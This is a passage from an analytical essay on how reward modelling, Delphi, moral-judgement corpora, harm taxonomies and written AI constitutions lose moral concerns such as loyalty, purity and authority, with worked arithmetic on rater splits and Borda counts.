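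The audit cannot show how scarce those two concerns are, because it has no category for either. Obi and colleagues built their list from 120 English-language articles in philosophy and the social study of technology, and they describe the result as mainly Western. Loyalty, purity and authority do not appear even among the narrower values listed under each heading. The nearest are unity, order and obeying the law. An annotator would probably have put the night nurse's question under duty and accountability, which covers both confidentiality and accountability. Advice to keep her colleague's secret and advice to report the overdose would then have received the same label.

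The researchers then trained a classifier on these labels and applied it to three full datasets. In the Anthropic data, wisdom and knowledge made up 33.84% of the replies that raters chose and 33.71% of those they rejected. Justice and rights made up 1.76% of both. A reward model learns only from differences between chosen and rejected replies, and on these labels there are almost none. This is unsurprising because both replies answer the same request, and the label mostly reflects what the request was about. The audit therefore indicates how often raters had a chance to express a concern, but not whether they favoured or rejected it.

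The other two datasets offered even fewer such occasions. In OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, which pair questions with researched answers, the classifier assigned 78.17% of items to wisdom and knowledge and only 0.04%, about eight of 19,578, to justice and rights. It assigned 0.17% of a set of instructions with GPT-4 answers to justice and rights. Shares this small are uncertain because the classifier was right on only 84% of the 500 items that people checked, and it did worst on empathy and well-being. The three datasets date from 2021 to 2023, and developers may now use a quite different mix.

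### Seventy raters against thirty

Suppose the right question does come up. One hundred raters compare two replies to the nurse: A urges her to tell the patient, and B urges her to stand by her colleague. Seventy pick A and thirty pick B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap between the two scores that best fits these picks is

r(A) − r(B) = ln(0.7 / 0.3) = ln(7/3) ≈ 0.85

One hundred undecided raters, each with a 70% chance of picking A, would produce the same gap. The reward model has no information about who made which pick, so it cannot distinguish a moral disagreement between two groups from hesitation within each person.

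The next step of RLHF turns this modest gap into near-unanimity. Developers train the language model to produce high-scoring replies but usually add a KL penalty, which lowers the model's total whenever its probabilities move away from those it started with. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the general solution to this problem. For two replies it comes to

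P(A) / P(B) = [P₀(A) / P₀(B)] × exp([r(A) − r(B)] / λ)

P₀ is the probability of a reply before this training, P is its probability afterwards, and λ is the strength of the penalty. If A and B start out equally likely and λ is 0.1, the odds of A over B become exp(0.847 / 0.1), or about 4,800 to 1, so the model gives A 99.98% of the time. The following table repeats the calculation for narrower majorities and a stronger penalty.

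| Raters who pick A | Score gap | How often the model gives A if λ = 1 | How often the model gives A if λ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55 of 100 | 0.20 | 55% | 88% |
| 60 of 100 | 0.41 | 60% | 98% |
| 70 of 100 | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% |

With a penalty of 1, the model would reproduce the raters' split exactly, but with a penalty of 0.1, a view held by 30% of raters would appear in about one in 4,800 replies. How often a minority's view appears therefore depends heavily on a setting that developers may have chosen for other reasons, such as keeping the model's prose fluent.

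For many questions this exaggeration is welcome. If 70% of raters can spot the correct dose of a drug, users want the correct dose every time. Reproducing the raters' split would also be a strange way to respect moral disagreement, since chance would decide which advice a nurse received. A better reply might explain what the nurse owes to the patient and to her colleague. But training can favour such a reply only if it scores well, and its score depends on what else the raters see.

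### Pooled scores as a Borda count

With more than two possible replies, a reward model fitted to pooled ratings in the standard way ranks the replies by Borda count, a voting rule that nobody chose. A reply's Borda count is the average probability that it beats each of the others. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this result in *Distributional Preference Learning* for ratings that depend on hidden context, which is anything that affects a rater's pick but is not an input to the reward model, such as the rater's identity or the instructions the rater was following. The proof assumes unlimited data, every pair equally likely to come up, and a reward model flexible enough to give any scores.

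Borda counts can favour an option that most people like less than a rival. Suppose the raters see three replies to the nurse: tell the patient, go to the manager first, or keep quiet. Sixty raters rank them in that order. The other forty rank the manager option highest, keeping quiet second and telling the patient last.

| Reply | Wins against the other two replies | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the patient | 60% against the manager, 60% against silence | 60% |
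| Go to the manager first | 40% against telling the patient, 100% against silence | 70% |
| Keep quiet | 40% against telling the patient, 0% against the manager | 20% |

The manager reply gets the highest score even though 60% of the raters would rather tell the patient. This could be a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks the manager reply last. But if developers had left silence out of the comparisons, telling the patient would have won 60 to 40. Including a reply that nobody ranks first can therefore change which of the other replies the assistant gives.

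Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that a Borda count gives raters who understand it a reason to misreport their preferences. If the sixty raters falsely claimed to prefer silence to the manager reply, that reply would fall to 40%, silence would rise to 50%, and their favourite would rank first with 60%. A group that cared a great deal about religious purity, for example, could do the same, as could its opponents.

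### Why strong convictions count no more than mild ones

The same paper illustrates another effect with a chatbot that advises high-school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. Training on their feedback teaches the chatbot to mention the grant less. This is slightly more convenient for most users, but it seriously harms students who cannot otherwise see how to afford college.

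In an invented example, 80% of users lose 1 point of utility when the chatbot mentions the grant, and the other 20% gain 50 points. Mentioning it raises average utility by 0.2 × 50 − 0.8 × 1 = 9.2 points. But replies that omit it win 80% of the comparisons, because each user's pick counts once, however much is at stake for them. With equal starting probabilities and a KL penalty of 0.1, the trained chatbot would omit the grant about a million times for each time it mentioned it.

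A formula in *Distributional Preference Learning* explains exactly what happens to intensity:

BC(a) = average over raters z of F_z(u(a, z))

Here BC(a) is the Borda count of option a, u(a, z) is its utility for rater z, and F_z converts that utility into a percentile, roughly the share of options that rater z likes less. Averaging percentiles loses how strongly each rater feels, which averaging utilities would preserve. Someone who holds a family grave sacred and someone who would mildly prefer it left alone may both rank digging it up last, so both would contribute a percentile of about zero.

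Pooling does no such damage if hidden context affects every option in the same random way, because the scores then rank options as average utility would. Ordinary carelessness might come close to meeting that condition, but deep convictions do not, because they concern some options far more than others.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons alone, however many it receives, so better fitting cannot solve the problem in general. Developers would need a different sort of answer from raters. If people could report the utility of each reply as a number, standard regression would recover the average. This would work only if one person's 50 meant the same as another's, and there is no agreed way to check that.

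It's also not obvious that intensity should count in full. The paper acknowledges that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. A fanatic may hate a neighbouring sect as intensely as a family cares about a grave. The problem is that percentiles limit the influence of both without regard to their reasons.

### Scores with a spread

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each reply a range of possible scores instead of one. In the simpler of two versions, the reward model produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, and the predicted probability that A beats B is

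P(A over B) = Φ([μ(A) − μ(B)] / √[σ(A)² + σ(B)²])

where Φ converts a distance on a bell curve into a probability. A reply on which picks are consistent gets a small σ, and one that sometimes wins and sometimes loses against the same rivals for no visible reason gets a large σ. The spread need not shrink as data accumulate, since it represents disagreement and not a shortage of examples.

They tested the method on the same Anthropic data that Obi and colleagues audited. Raters had judged half the pairs by which reply was more helpful and half by which was less harmful, and the reward model had no information about which instruction applied to which pair. They measured r², the share of the variation in scores that comes from the replies and not from hidden context. For the bell-curve version, r² was 0.89 on the helpfulness pairs and 0.77 on the harmlessness pairs, but only 0.53 on the two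 combined. A developer could infer from that drop that the data mixed different standards, even if nobody had recorded them.

Developers can also use the spread to make a system cautious, by lowering the score of any reply on which judgements vary widely. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this penalty on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data scored the harmful answer above the safe one for 25.1% of the prompts. With the penalty, the figure fell to 20.3% in the bell-curve version and 13.4% in the other, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by about two percentage points. Without the penalty, both versions did worse than the ordinary model, so the improvement came from the penalty.

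This method restores some of what pooling loses, but not how strongly raters feel. If forty raters in a hundred reject a reply, their picks and σ are the same whether they find it distasteful or unforgivable. A large σ also doesn't identify the concern that divides people. Penalising replies for a large σ could even make matters worse for contested concerns. A reply that takes the colleague's plea seriously might divide raters and lose points, while a bland one that mentions no obligations would keep its score. The paper also encourages developers to read the replies with the widest spread, which seems more useful for moral questions.

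### Values that come with the base model

A reward model's values come from the language model it is built on as well as from raters' choices. Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further to produce scores, so it starts with the associations that model learned from its original text. Christian and colleagues tested whether these associations survive the further training. They gave 54 variations of a simple question to ten leading open reward models, some built on Google's Gemma models and the others on Meta's Llama models. Half the variations asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, or something similar, and half asked for the worst. Because a reward model can score any reply, the researchers could compare how each one ranked more than 2,000 words as answers.

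They sorted the words with two dictionaries from psychology. One separates words about agency, which means pursuing individual goals (freedom, success, ability), from words about communion, which means forming and keeping relationships (love, family, friendship). The other lists words for the five original moral foundations. The table shows which group of reward models ranked each kind of word higher.

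| Words for | Asked for the greatest thing | Asked for the worst thing |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Llama-based | Gemma-based |
| Communion | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
| Care | Gemma-based | Llama-based |
| Fairness | Llama-based | No clear difference |
| Authority | Llama-based | Llama-based |
| Loyalty | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |
| Purity | Gemma-based | Gemma-based |

When the question changes from the greatest thing to the worst, the order of the Gemma-based and Llama-based models reverses for agency, communion and care, as one would expect if the models differed in values. It doesn't reverse for authority, loyalty and purity. Gemma-based models, for example, rank loyalty words higher than Llama-based ones do on both questions. That may reflect how readily such words come up as answers of any kind, so it's weak evidence that one group values loyalty more. Taken at face value, the middle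 column also groups fairness with authority, and care with loyalty and purity, which doesn't match the usual division between individualizing and binding concerns.

Gemma-based and Llama-based models showed medium-sized differences in agency and communion but still had much in common, with both giving high scores to love and related words. The ten highest-scoring words for Gemma-based models included an average of five communion words and no agency words, compared with 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words for Llama-based models.

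Christian and colleagues found the same split between agency and communion in the word probabilities of the underlying language models, including versions not yet trained as assistants. In all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes, the Llama model leaned towards "Freedom" and the Gemma model towards "Love". The difference tended to grow with model size.

The ten reward models came from several developers and might have differed for other reasons, so the researchers also trained their own from a small Llama model and a small Gemma model, using identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap in agency and communion was widest at the start, narrowed during roughly the first third of training and then stayed about the same. In further runs with 13,000 to 106,000 pairs, more data narrowed the gap, and it seemed to take roughly 100,000 pairs or more to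 offset it. Which collection the pairs came from made little difference.

Two exceptions suggest that 100,000 pairs is not a general threshold. Reward models built on Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, favoured communion even more than Gemma-based ones, and training on 106,000 pairs did not close their gap with the others. Another team's Llama- and Gemma-based reward models still differed strikingly after more than 630,000 pairs. That team used a method designed to preserve the original language model's abilities, which may have preserved its leanings too.

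These experiments used one-word answers, and the controlled runs used models of two to three billion parameters, small by current standards. Even so, they suggest what might shape a reward model's values when the raters' picks don't fully determine them. If care and loyalty go together in every training pair, many different weights fit the picks equally well, and the base model's existing associations could determine which weights the reward model learns. Christian and colleagues did not test that directly, but the gap narrowed with more data, which is consistent with it.

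The base model also affects an assistant's replies in a second way, through the starting probabilities in the KL formula, and this effect is largest where raters are most evenly divided. If 55 raters in 100 pick A and the penalty is 0.1, training multiplies the odds of A by about 7.4. A language model that was ten times as likely to produce B before this training will still produce B more often afterwards, even though most raters preferred A. If 70 raters preferred A, the same starting odds would hardly matter.

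### Whose opinions the scores match

Developers might try to add a missing concern by recruiting raters who hold it. A first step would be to find out whose opinions reward models already match. In *Reward Model Perspectives*, Elle (2025) compared seven open reward models with US survey answers from 60 demographic groups. Each model scored every possible answer to 493 multiple-choice questions. Elle converted the scores into percentages and measured how far they were from the percentages of each group who chose each answer.

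The overall match depended mostly on the model. On a second dataset, with feedback from people who had talked to chatbots, the match with all respondents together ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across models, where 1 is a perfect match. But on the survey questions, the order of groups from best to worst matched was similar across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67. People from the American South and people with less formal education were matched best. Some religious groups and people with more extreme political views were among the worst matched.

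We would expect a poor match with religious groups if concerns such as purity had dropped out, but the survey covered politics, science and personal relationships, not moral foundations. The method may also explain part of the pattern. If a reward model scores all the answers about equally, the resulting percentages are nearly equal too, which puts them closest to the groups whose members disagree most with each other. The study examined finished reward models, so we cannot separate the raters' influence from the base model's.

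Elle also tried telling the reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, which is cheaper than recruiting new raters. The instruction had very small effects in all three phrasings tested, and most of the models matched the groups better without it. Elle gathered most of these data in the third quarter of 2024, and reward models built on newer language models may respond more to such instructions.

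## How systems trained on harm and care treat other concerns

Developers teach AI systems about harm and care in several ways. Some ask raters which reply is less harmful, or check texts against a list of harms. Others collect plain verdicts on everyday conduct, such as "it's rude" or "it's wrong", or write principles for a model to follow. These methods lose moral concerns other than harm at different stages, and some lose far more than others.

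### Delphi's verdicts

Delphi is a language model that predicts moral verdicts. Given a short description of an act, it outputs a few words of judgement, such as "it's good" for "helping a friend" and "it's bad" for "helping a friend spread fake news". *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021) presented the model and a public demo that attracted over four million queries.

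Delphi learned from the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of 1.7 million crowdsourced judgements. Most come from Social Chemistry, a dataset of rules of thumb about everyday situations, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". Three smaller datasets contribute short stories with a moral and an immoral action, clear-cut ethical cases and offensive social media posts. The judgements go well beyond harm. Many concern what people owe to family and friends, such as those about cutting off contact with one's parents, favouring one child over another or ghosting a best friend.

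Much of this variety disappears in Delphi's output. Delphi labels each act positive, negative or discretionary (up to the individual) and gives a short phrase. The phrase can preserve part of the reason, since "dangerous", "rude" and "disgusting" suggest different concerns. But for their automatic tests, the researchers merged the positive and discretionary labels and sorted about 1,000 phrases into two groups, positive and negative. A model that answered "dangerous" where people had answered "disgusting" would still be scored as correct. Crowdworkers also checked 1,000 of Delphi's answers to unseen cases and found 92.8% of them plausible, compared with 60.2% for GPT-3.

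Delphi's researchers chose not to separate moral rules from social conventions, citing psychologists who deny a coherent line between them. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) objects that Delphi therefore mixes moral judgements with other kinds. Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. The complaint is fair, but deleting religious rules from the data would remove much of what a system could learn about purity. It would be better to label each judgement with the kind of rule behind it.

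The journal version, *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), makes more modest claims. It describes Delphi as a predictor of US participants' judgements and acknowledges that the annotators were mostly educated and white. Delphi answers "it is normal" when asked about eating with the left hand in India, although many people there consider it unclean. Other researchers gave Delphi standard morality questionnaires and found that its answers, despite some inconsistencies, tended to mirror the moral principles of the groups who had annotated its data.

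Corrections to such a model cover only the concerns that somebody tests for. Jiang and colleagues tested Delphi's fairness by combining 213 social identities with 38 human rights, as in "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi denied the right in 1.3% of cases, most often for identities defined by wealth or class. The researchers had people correct its answers to 78,131 queries from the demo, most of them about gender, race and other identities. After training on the corrections, the error rate fell to 0.7%. Similar training might have taught Delphi about the left hand, but someone would first have had to notice that error and collect judgements from people who share the custom.

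Some evidence suggests that training on verdicts can make a system's behaviour reflect concerns other than care. The same researchers used Delphi to choose among sentences from a story generator, and annotators rated the stories for care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity, but not authority. Delphi's choices improved on the strongest alternatives by 12.1% to 30.5%. However, kind characters may also strike readers as loyal, so the ratings don't show what Delphi would choose when loyalty and care conflict.

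### Reasons in the Moral Integrity Corpus

Ziems, Yu and colleagues (2022) collected reasons as well as verdicts in *The Moral Integrity Corpus*. They took open-ended questions from Reddit, had three early chatbots answer them, and kept the exchanges with moral content. For each exchange, three annotators each independently wrote a rule of thumb that could explain why the answer was acceptable or not. They then marked which moral foundations their rule involved, how many people worldwide would agree with it, and how serious it would be to break it. The corpus contains about 99,000 distinct rules for 38,000 exchanges.

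In one exchange, a chatbot claims to smoke marijuana illegally to relieve anxiety. The rules include "breaking the law is wrong", which concerns authority, and "it is bad to use harmful substances", which concerns care. Another rule allows people to try recreational drugs, which concerns liberty. A single harm score for the reply would have preserved very little of these distinctions.

Annotators could choose several foundations or none, and sanctity was a minority label. The researchers also trained classifiers to predict the labels. The table gives the better classifier's F1 scores, which run from 0 to 100 and fall when a classifier misses labels or adds wrong ones.

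| Concern | An example given to annotators | F1 of the better classifier | F1 of human annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care | You shouldn't abuse your kids | 75.3 | 57.3 |
| Fairness | Parents should not have a favorite child | 59.6 | 35.1 |
| Liberty | It is bad to stop people from voting | 58.0 | 32.1 |
| Loyalty | You shouldn't flake on your friends | 62.7 | 48.2 |
| Authority | You should respect your teachers | 54.3 | 37.8 |
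| Sanctity | You shouldn't do drugs | 40.8 | 30.8 |

The classifier recognised care far more reliably than sanctity. A shortage of sanctity examples probably explains part of the gap, but people also found sanctity harder to identify than any other concern. Loyalty, a binding concern, was the second easiest to recognise for both people and the classifier, which doesn't fit a simple split between individualizing and binding concerns.

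Promises and honesty have no label of their own here either. The instructions defined loyalty partly as keeping promises to one's own group, and the annotators' qualifying test gave loyalty as the correct label for "lying is wrong". Ziems and colleagues considered adding honesty as a separate foundation but did not find it in an early look at the data. A lie to a stranger is easy to overlook if lying counts as a betrayal of one's group.

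The ratings of seriousness and agreement could also reduce the weight given to some concerns. One annotator wrote that it is good to be involved in a community of faith, labelled the rule loyalty and sanctity, rated breaking it 1 out of 5 for seriousness, and estimated that about half the world would agree with it. A rule against killing one's partner got a 5 and nearly universal agreement. Ziems and colleagues planned to use the corpus to train penalties for immoral replies. If a developer multiplied seriousness by agreement, the rule about faith would count for 0.5 and the rule about killing for about 5. That order is sensible, but a filter set to catch only serious breaches would always miss breaches of the rule about faith. Conservative-leaning annotators in this project weighted the five original foundations more evenly than liberals did, but they wrote only 22% of the annotations.

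### Harm ratings and harm lists

Developers of commercial assistants have mostly relied on narrower judgements, such as which of two replies is less harmful. When Anthropic collected the best-known set of such ratings, it did not define harm for the raters and mostly let them interpret it themselves. A rater who thought that betraying a friend harms the friend could therefore judge a reply that encouraged disloyalty to be more harmful.

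A harm taxonomy, which lists the kinds of harm a system should avoid, leaves annotators less freedom. The list typically includes violence, hate speech, self-harm and leaks of private information. A classifier trained on annotators' marks gives each new text a probability for every category, and developers block any text with a probability above a set threshold. Varshney, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) note in *Scopes of Alignment* that such filters need few resources to run but may not capture everything people want from a system's behaviour. For example, if the list has no category for betrayal, annotators cannot record it, however strongly they feel about it.

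Varshney and colleagues describe the three standard aims of this training as helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty, and criticise them all as generic values that ignore context. Still, honesty adds a concern that a list of harms would leave out, since some lies hurt nobody.

### What written principles add

Written principles can cover any concern that can be put into words. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model drafts a reply, criticises it using a principle and rewrites it. A model also compares pairs of replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, and these choices are used instead of human ones to train a reward model. The constitution that Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 goes well beyond harm. Its list of things to weigh when a request carries risks includes fairness, privacy, human dignity, the rule of law and legitimate authority, and human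 relationships, communities and traditions. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, has rules on honesty, fairness and privacy. It also has a chain of command that ranks OpenAI's instructions above developers' and developers' above users'. This chain concerns authority over the model and has little to do with duties between people, such as a daughter's to her father.

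Naming a concern does not ensure that it influences training. If a model picks which of two replies better respects "traditions", its pick depends on how it interprets the word. Neither document assigns numbers to the concerns it lists. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues (2026) reviewed 94 papers on aligning AI with human values. Most did not define values and used preferences as a stand-in. Ahmed and colleagues also warn that replacing human annotators with models could remove ways for people to contest a system's values.

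Jiang and colleagues tried a more explicit use of principles after Delphi went wrong on queries such as "performing genocide if it creates jobs". Their hybrid system works on an act like shooting a bear to save a child as follows:

1. It splits the description into parts, here shooting a bear and saving a child, and produces paraphrases.
2. It collects Delphi's verdicts on all of these.
3. It adds verdicts from ten moral rules by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill" and "do not cause pain".
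4. It discards the verdicts that conflict with the rest, keeping as much of the whole consistent as possible, and reads off the answer.

Accuracy rose by 3.7% on provocative queries but fell by 2.0% on ordinary ones. Gert's rules also include keeping promises and doing one's duty, so a system can have explicit rules about more than harm. But the rule about promises can affect the verdict only if an earlier step has detected that someone made a promise.

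### Three acts and a harm score

Many people think the following three acts are wrong, although none of them obviously injures anyone. A man alone at home cleans his toilet with his country's flag. An employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. A seventeen-year-old girl ignores her father's ten o'clock curfew and comes home at eleven. A system trained on harm can deal with each act in three ways.

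| Act | Translated into harm | Treated as offence or convention | Scored as nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flag | Veterans would feel hurt if they knew | It's gross | Nobody saw, and the toilet is clean |
| The joke | The company may lose customers | It's unprofessional | Everyone laughed |
| The late return | She could have had an accident, and her father worried | It's rude | She was safe |

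Translation into harm makes the system disapprove of the act, but for a reason that may not hold in the next case. If the act with the flag is wrong only because veterans might feel hurt, closing the bathroom door makes it acceptable, whereas someone who holds the flag sacred thinks the door makes no difference. If the joke is wrong only because of lost customers, it becomes acceptable once the competitors have read the published accounts. Translation can even reverse the verdict in the daughter's case, because an annotator who thinks about control could see the father as harming a nearly grown woman by restricting her.

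Treating an act as an offence or a breach of convention keeps some disapproval but usually makes it mild. Delphi can express mild disapproval with phrases such as "it is rude" and "it is inappropriate". A harm filter often cannot, because it blocks a text only above a threshold. Suppose a harm score multiplies the chance that someone gets hurt by how badly they would be hurt, on a scale from 0 to 100. The flag scores 0.3, for a 1% chance that a veteran finds out and a hurt of 30. The joke scores 4, for a 10% chance of damage worth 40, and the late return scores 2, for a 2% chance of a serious accident worth 100. With a threshold of 10, all three acts pass, just as they would with scores of zero.

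The low scores may be right for a content filter, since few people want software to block a joke about a company's sales. They matter more when the same training shapes advice. If an employee who made such a joke asks whether he should apologise to his colleagues, he needs an assistant that can identify why they might mind, even if the joke did them no harm.

### Is every wrong a perceived harm?

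Whether a system trained on judgements of harm misses other moral concerns depends partly on a dispute in psychology. Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray defend dyadic morality, the view that people judge an act immoral when they perceive an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable patient, meaning anyone or anything that can suffer harm. The agent and patient form the dyad. The harm need not be physical or even real. If someone believes that desecrating a flag harms the nation, Schein and Gray would explain her moral judgement by her perception of the nation as a victim. On their view, loyalty, authority and purity name different ways people think harm comes about.

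Several findings support the view that moral judgements rest on perceived harm. Across many kinds of wrongdoing, people rate more harmful acts as more immoral. When Gray and his colleagues asked people about supposedly harmless wrongs, those given very little time to answer saw more victims. This suggests that people perceive harm quickly and don't just invent it afterwards to defend themselves. Gray has also argued that researchers' purity scenarios tend to be bizarre as well as impure, so strong reactions to them may reflect their strangeness.

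Defenders of moral foundations theory point to acts that people condemn even while agreeing that nobody suffered. In the early 1990s, Haidt and two colleagues presented 360 Brazilian and American adults and children with stories such as the one about the flag and the toilet. Students at elite universities tended to see the acts as matters of convention or personal preference, but most other participants, especially in Brazil, treated them as moral issues. Among those who did, emotional reactions predicted the judgements better than beliefs about harm did. In later interviews, Haidt found that some people kept their moral verdict after running out of reasons for it. Critics reply that many such participants did have a reason, because they never believed the assurance that no harm would follow.

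The other main argument for separate foundations is that people's purity scores help to predict their attitudes to issues such as abortion and same-sex marriage, even after researchers account for their politics and religious observance. If purity were only another name for perceived harm, we might expect a measure of concern about harm to predict these attitudes instead. The finding is less decisive than it looks, because purity questionnaires cover religious and sexual norms, and some of their items are close to questions about the issues they are used to predict.

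A simple model shows what would have to be true for either view to win:

wrongness = a + b × perceived harm + c × perceived disloyalty

Researchers could ask the same people to rate many acts for wrongness, harm and disloyalty, and then estimate b, the weight of harm, and c, the weight of disloyalty. If Schein and Gray are right, c should be close to zero, because disloyalty would affect judgements only through the harm that people see in it. If loyalty counts separately, c should stay above zero. But c could also be close to zero if people who already disapprove of an act are more likely to see harm in it, because their harm ratings would then include the effect of disloyalty. An experiment that changed perceived harm while keeping disloyalty the same would be more informative than collecting more ratings.

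"Harm" could also be defined so broadly that no evidence would count against the theory. In the instructions for the Moral Integrity Corpus, harm includes wishing that someone would suffer "physically, emotionally, socially, intellectually, or spiritually". Because spiritual suffering is included, an annotator could call almost any breach of purity a harm. Schein and Gray can reply that their claim is about perceived harm, which researchers can measure. That is a reasonable reply, but it means that harm in their theory is much broader than harm in a safety taxonomy.

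### Whose perception of harm

If Schein and Gray are right, a system trained on harm could in principle learn all of morality, as long as its training captured every harm that people perceive. People everywhere may judge wrongs by looking for an agent who harms a victim, but they disagree about who can be an agent or a victim and what counts as harm. Varshney and colleagues ask whether unborn children are vulnerable patients, whether the weather or an AI system is an intentional agent, and whether saying a mantra can cause damage. They call dyadic morality less universal than moral foundations theory because of such disagreements. For example, a Brahmin who believes that a son's haircut harms his dead father sees the father as a victim, but most American raters would not.

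A harm-trained system learns the perceptions of whoever supplied the judgements. If the judgements follow a taxonomy, the people who wrote it have already decided which victims count. If raters judge freely, they decide, but rare perceptions can disappear when developers combine the ratings. Suppose one person in ten sees a victim in the flag case, and developers label an act harmful if at least two of three raters see one. The chance of that label is 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³, or 2.8%. If three people in ten see a victim, the chance is still 21.6%. If a language model gives the ratings, they depend on the perceptions that its own training has made likely, and there may be no group of people to ask about them.

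If the pluralists are right, better sampling would not be enough, because even if everyone rated how harmful the employee's joke was, the ratings would not show how disloyal it was. Developers would need to ask separate questions about loyalty, authority and purity, or at least ask about wrongness without mentioning harm. Delphi's data come closer to meeting this need than harmlessness ratings do, although Delphi reduces those data to a few labels.

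The two views therefore imply different repairs, but neither gives much support to using a fixed list of harms written by one group. The evidence does not yet settle which view is correct, so developers would do well to collect ratings of both harm and wrongness from the same people. Where the two ratings differ, a system trained on harm alone would miss some judgements of wrongness, whatever the psychological explanation. The ratings would not show whether those judgements deserve any weight, and some philosophers argue that disgust at impurity, for instance, is no guide to right and wrong.

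### Care for particular people

A system trained on care can also miss part of what people mean by care. Moral foundations theory treats care as sensitivity to suffering, whoever suffers, while the ethics of care, a tradition in moral philosophy, begins with relationships. In the early 1980s, the psychologist Carol Gilligan argued that prevailing theories of moral development favoured abstract rights and rules. She thought they undervalued a way of thinking about morality in terms of connection and responsibility, which she heard in interviews with women. The philosopher Nel Noddings developed the idea into an account of caring as a relation between the person who cares and the person who receives care. For her, a mother's duty to her child comes from their relationship and cannot be reduced to a general duty to prevent suffering.

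An impartial harm score leaves out the special duty people have to those close to them. Suppose a woman can spend an afternoon with either her lonely father in hospital or a lonelier stranger on the same ward. Her visit would reduce her father's loneliness by 3 points or the stranger's by 4, so a score that counts only suffering favours the stranger. Noddings would say that the extra point does not cancel the woman's responsibility to her father. This responsibility is itself a matter of care, and more harm data would not correct its omission.

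Developers could add a bonus for relatives, but that would capture only part of Noddings's idea of care. She distrusted general rules because good care depends on attention to what this person needs now. She also thought that care is incomplete unless the other person receives it as care. If the father would rather sleep, visiting him out of duty is not especially kind. In a related criticism, Varshney and colleagues say that current training follows the golden rule and its negative counterpart, which start from what the person acting would want. They would add the "platinum rule" of treating others as they would like to be treated.

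Moral foundations theory tends to place duties to family and friends under foundations other than care. In the Moral Integrity Corpus, "you should be there for your family" is an example of loyalty, so a developer who filtered the corpus for care would discard it. Delphi's data include many judgements about parents, partners and friends, and Delphi can take a relationship into account if the user describes it. Its published examples include both ignoring a phone call from one's parents and ignoring a call from parents "who abandoned you". Harm taxonomies rarely allow for such detail, because they classify texts by content rather than by who owes what to whom.

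Partiality has dangers. A manager who cares only for his own family may give them all the jobs, and critics of Noddings worried that her early account left too little room for duties to distant strangers. But some particular duties come with a role, and impartial people accept them too. Varshney and colleagues give the example of a lawyer who must not reveal incriminating conversations with a client. They connect it with a distinction in Indian thought between *sādhāraṇa-dharma*, duties common to everyone, and *viśeṣa-dharma*, duties particular to a person's situation. A system that scores harm might well favour disclosure if the client is dangerous, unless someone has told it that the listener is his lawyer and what that role requires.

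## What trained models' moral judgements leave out

Moral concerns can be lost at several stages of training, but only tests of finished models can show how much has been lost. Researchers have given models and people the same cases and compared their answers. The models are lenient about disloyalty, and they draw on fewer values than people do when explaining their verdicts. Results on other measures are less clear-cut.

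### Ratings of wrongness

Kirgis asked 21 models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI to rate 116 moral foundations vignettes on the usual scale from 0 to 4. For most models, he averaged ten separate answers to each vignette. For the others, he averaged the three most likely ratings, weighted by the probabilities the model gave them. He then subtracted the average rating given by a US sample in a study published in 2015, and averaged the differences within each concern. A positive result means the models judged breaches of that concern more severely than the US sample did.

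The results were positive for care, fairness and liberty and negative for loyalty, authority and purity. The models' ratings were furthest from the American ratings on loyalty, and OpenAI's models rated disloyal acts especially leniently. The models also differed from one another mainly on loyalty.

The larger and more recent models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were further from the American ratings than smaller and older ones, mostly because they gave less weight to loyalty and authority and more to care, fairness and liberty. Models from Meta, DeepSeek and xAI stayed closer. Kirgis describes this as a drift that comes with greater capability, but he had only two to six models from each company, and newer models differ from older ones in training data and methods as well as size.

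The data only partly fit the idea that models trade the binding concerns for the individualizing ones. Models strict about loyalty tended to be strict about authority and purity. But models strict about care were also often strict about authority and purity, and not especially strict about fairness. Kirgis suspects this comes from companies' efforts to prevent toxic output of any kind.

He calls his findings preliminary because he had few vignettes and only one human sample. Another possible explanation is that models stretch the scale. Suppose a model gives 3.4 to acts that Americans rate 3, and 0.6 to acts that they rate 1. If the loyalty scenes are milder on average than the care scenes, the model will seem lenient about loyalty and severe about care even though it treats the two concerns alike. The bottom of the scale shows some sign of stretching, since most of the models rated merely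 odd behaviour at about zero, lower than the Americans did. Comparing loyalty scenes with care scenes that Americans find equally wrong would show how much of the gap stretching doesn't explain.

Comparing two of the published vignettes could similarly test Kirgis's conjecture that models give loyalty less weight because it conflicts with honesty. In one, an employee jokes with competitors about his company's bad year, which is disloyal partly because it is candid. In the other, a college president sings a rival school's fight song at a pep rally, which does not involve honesty. If the conjecture is right, models should judge the joke more leniently than Americans do, but the song about as severely. Kirgis did not make this comparison.

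### The values that models mention

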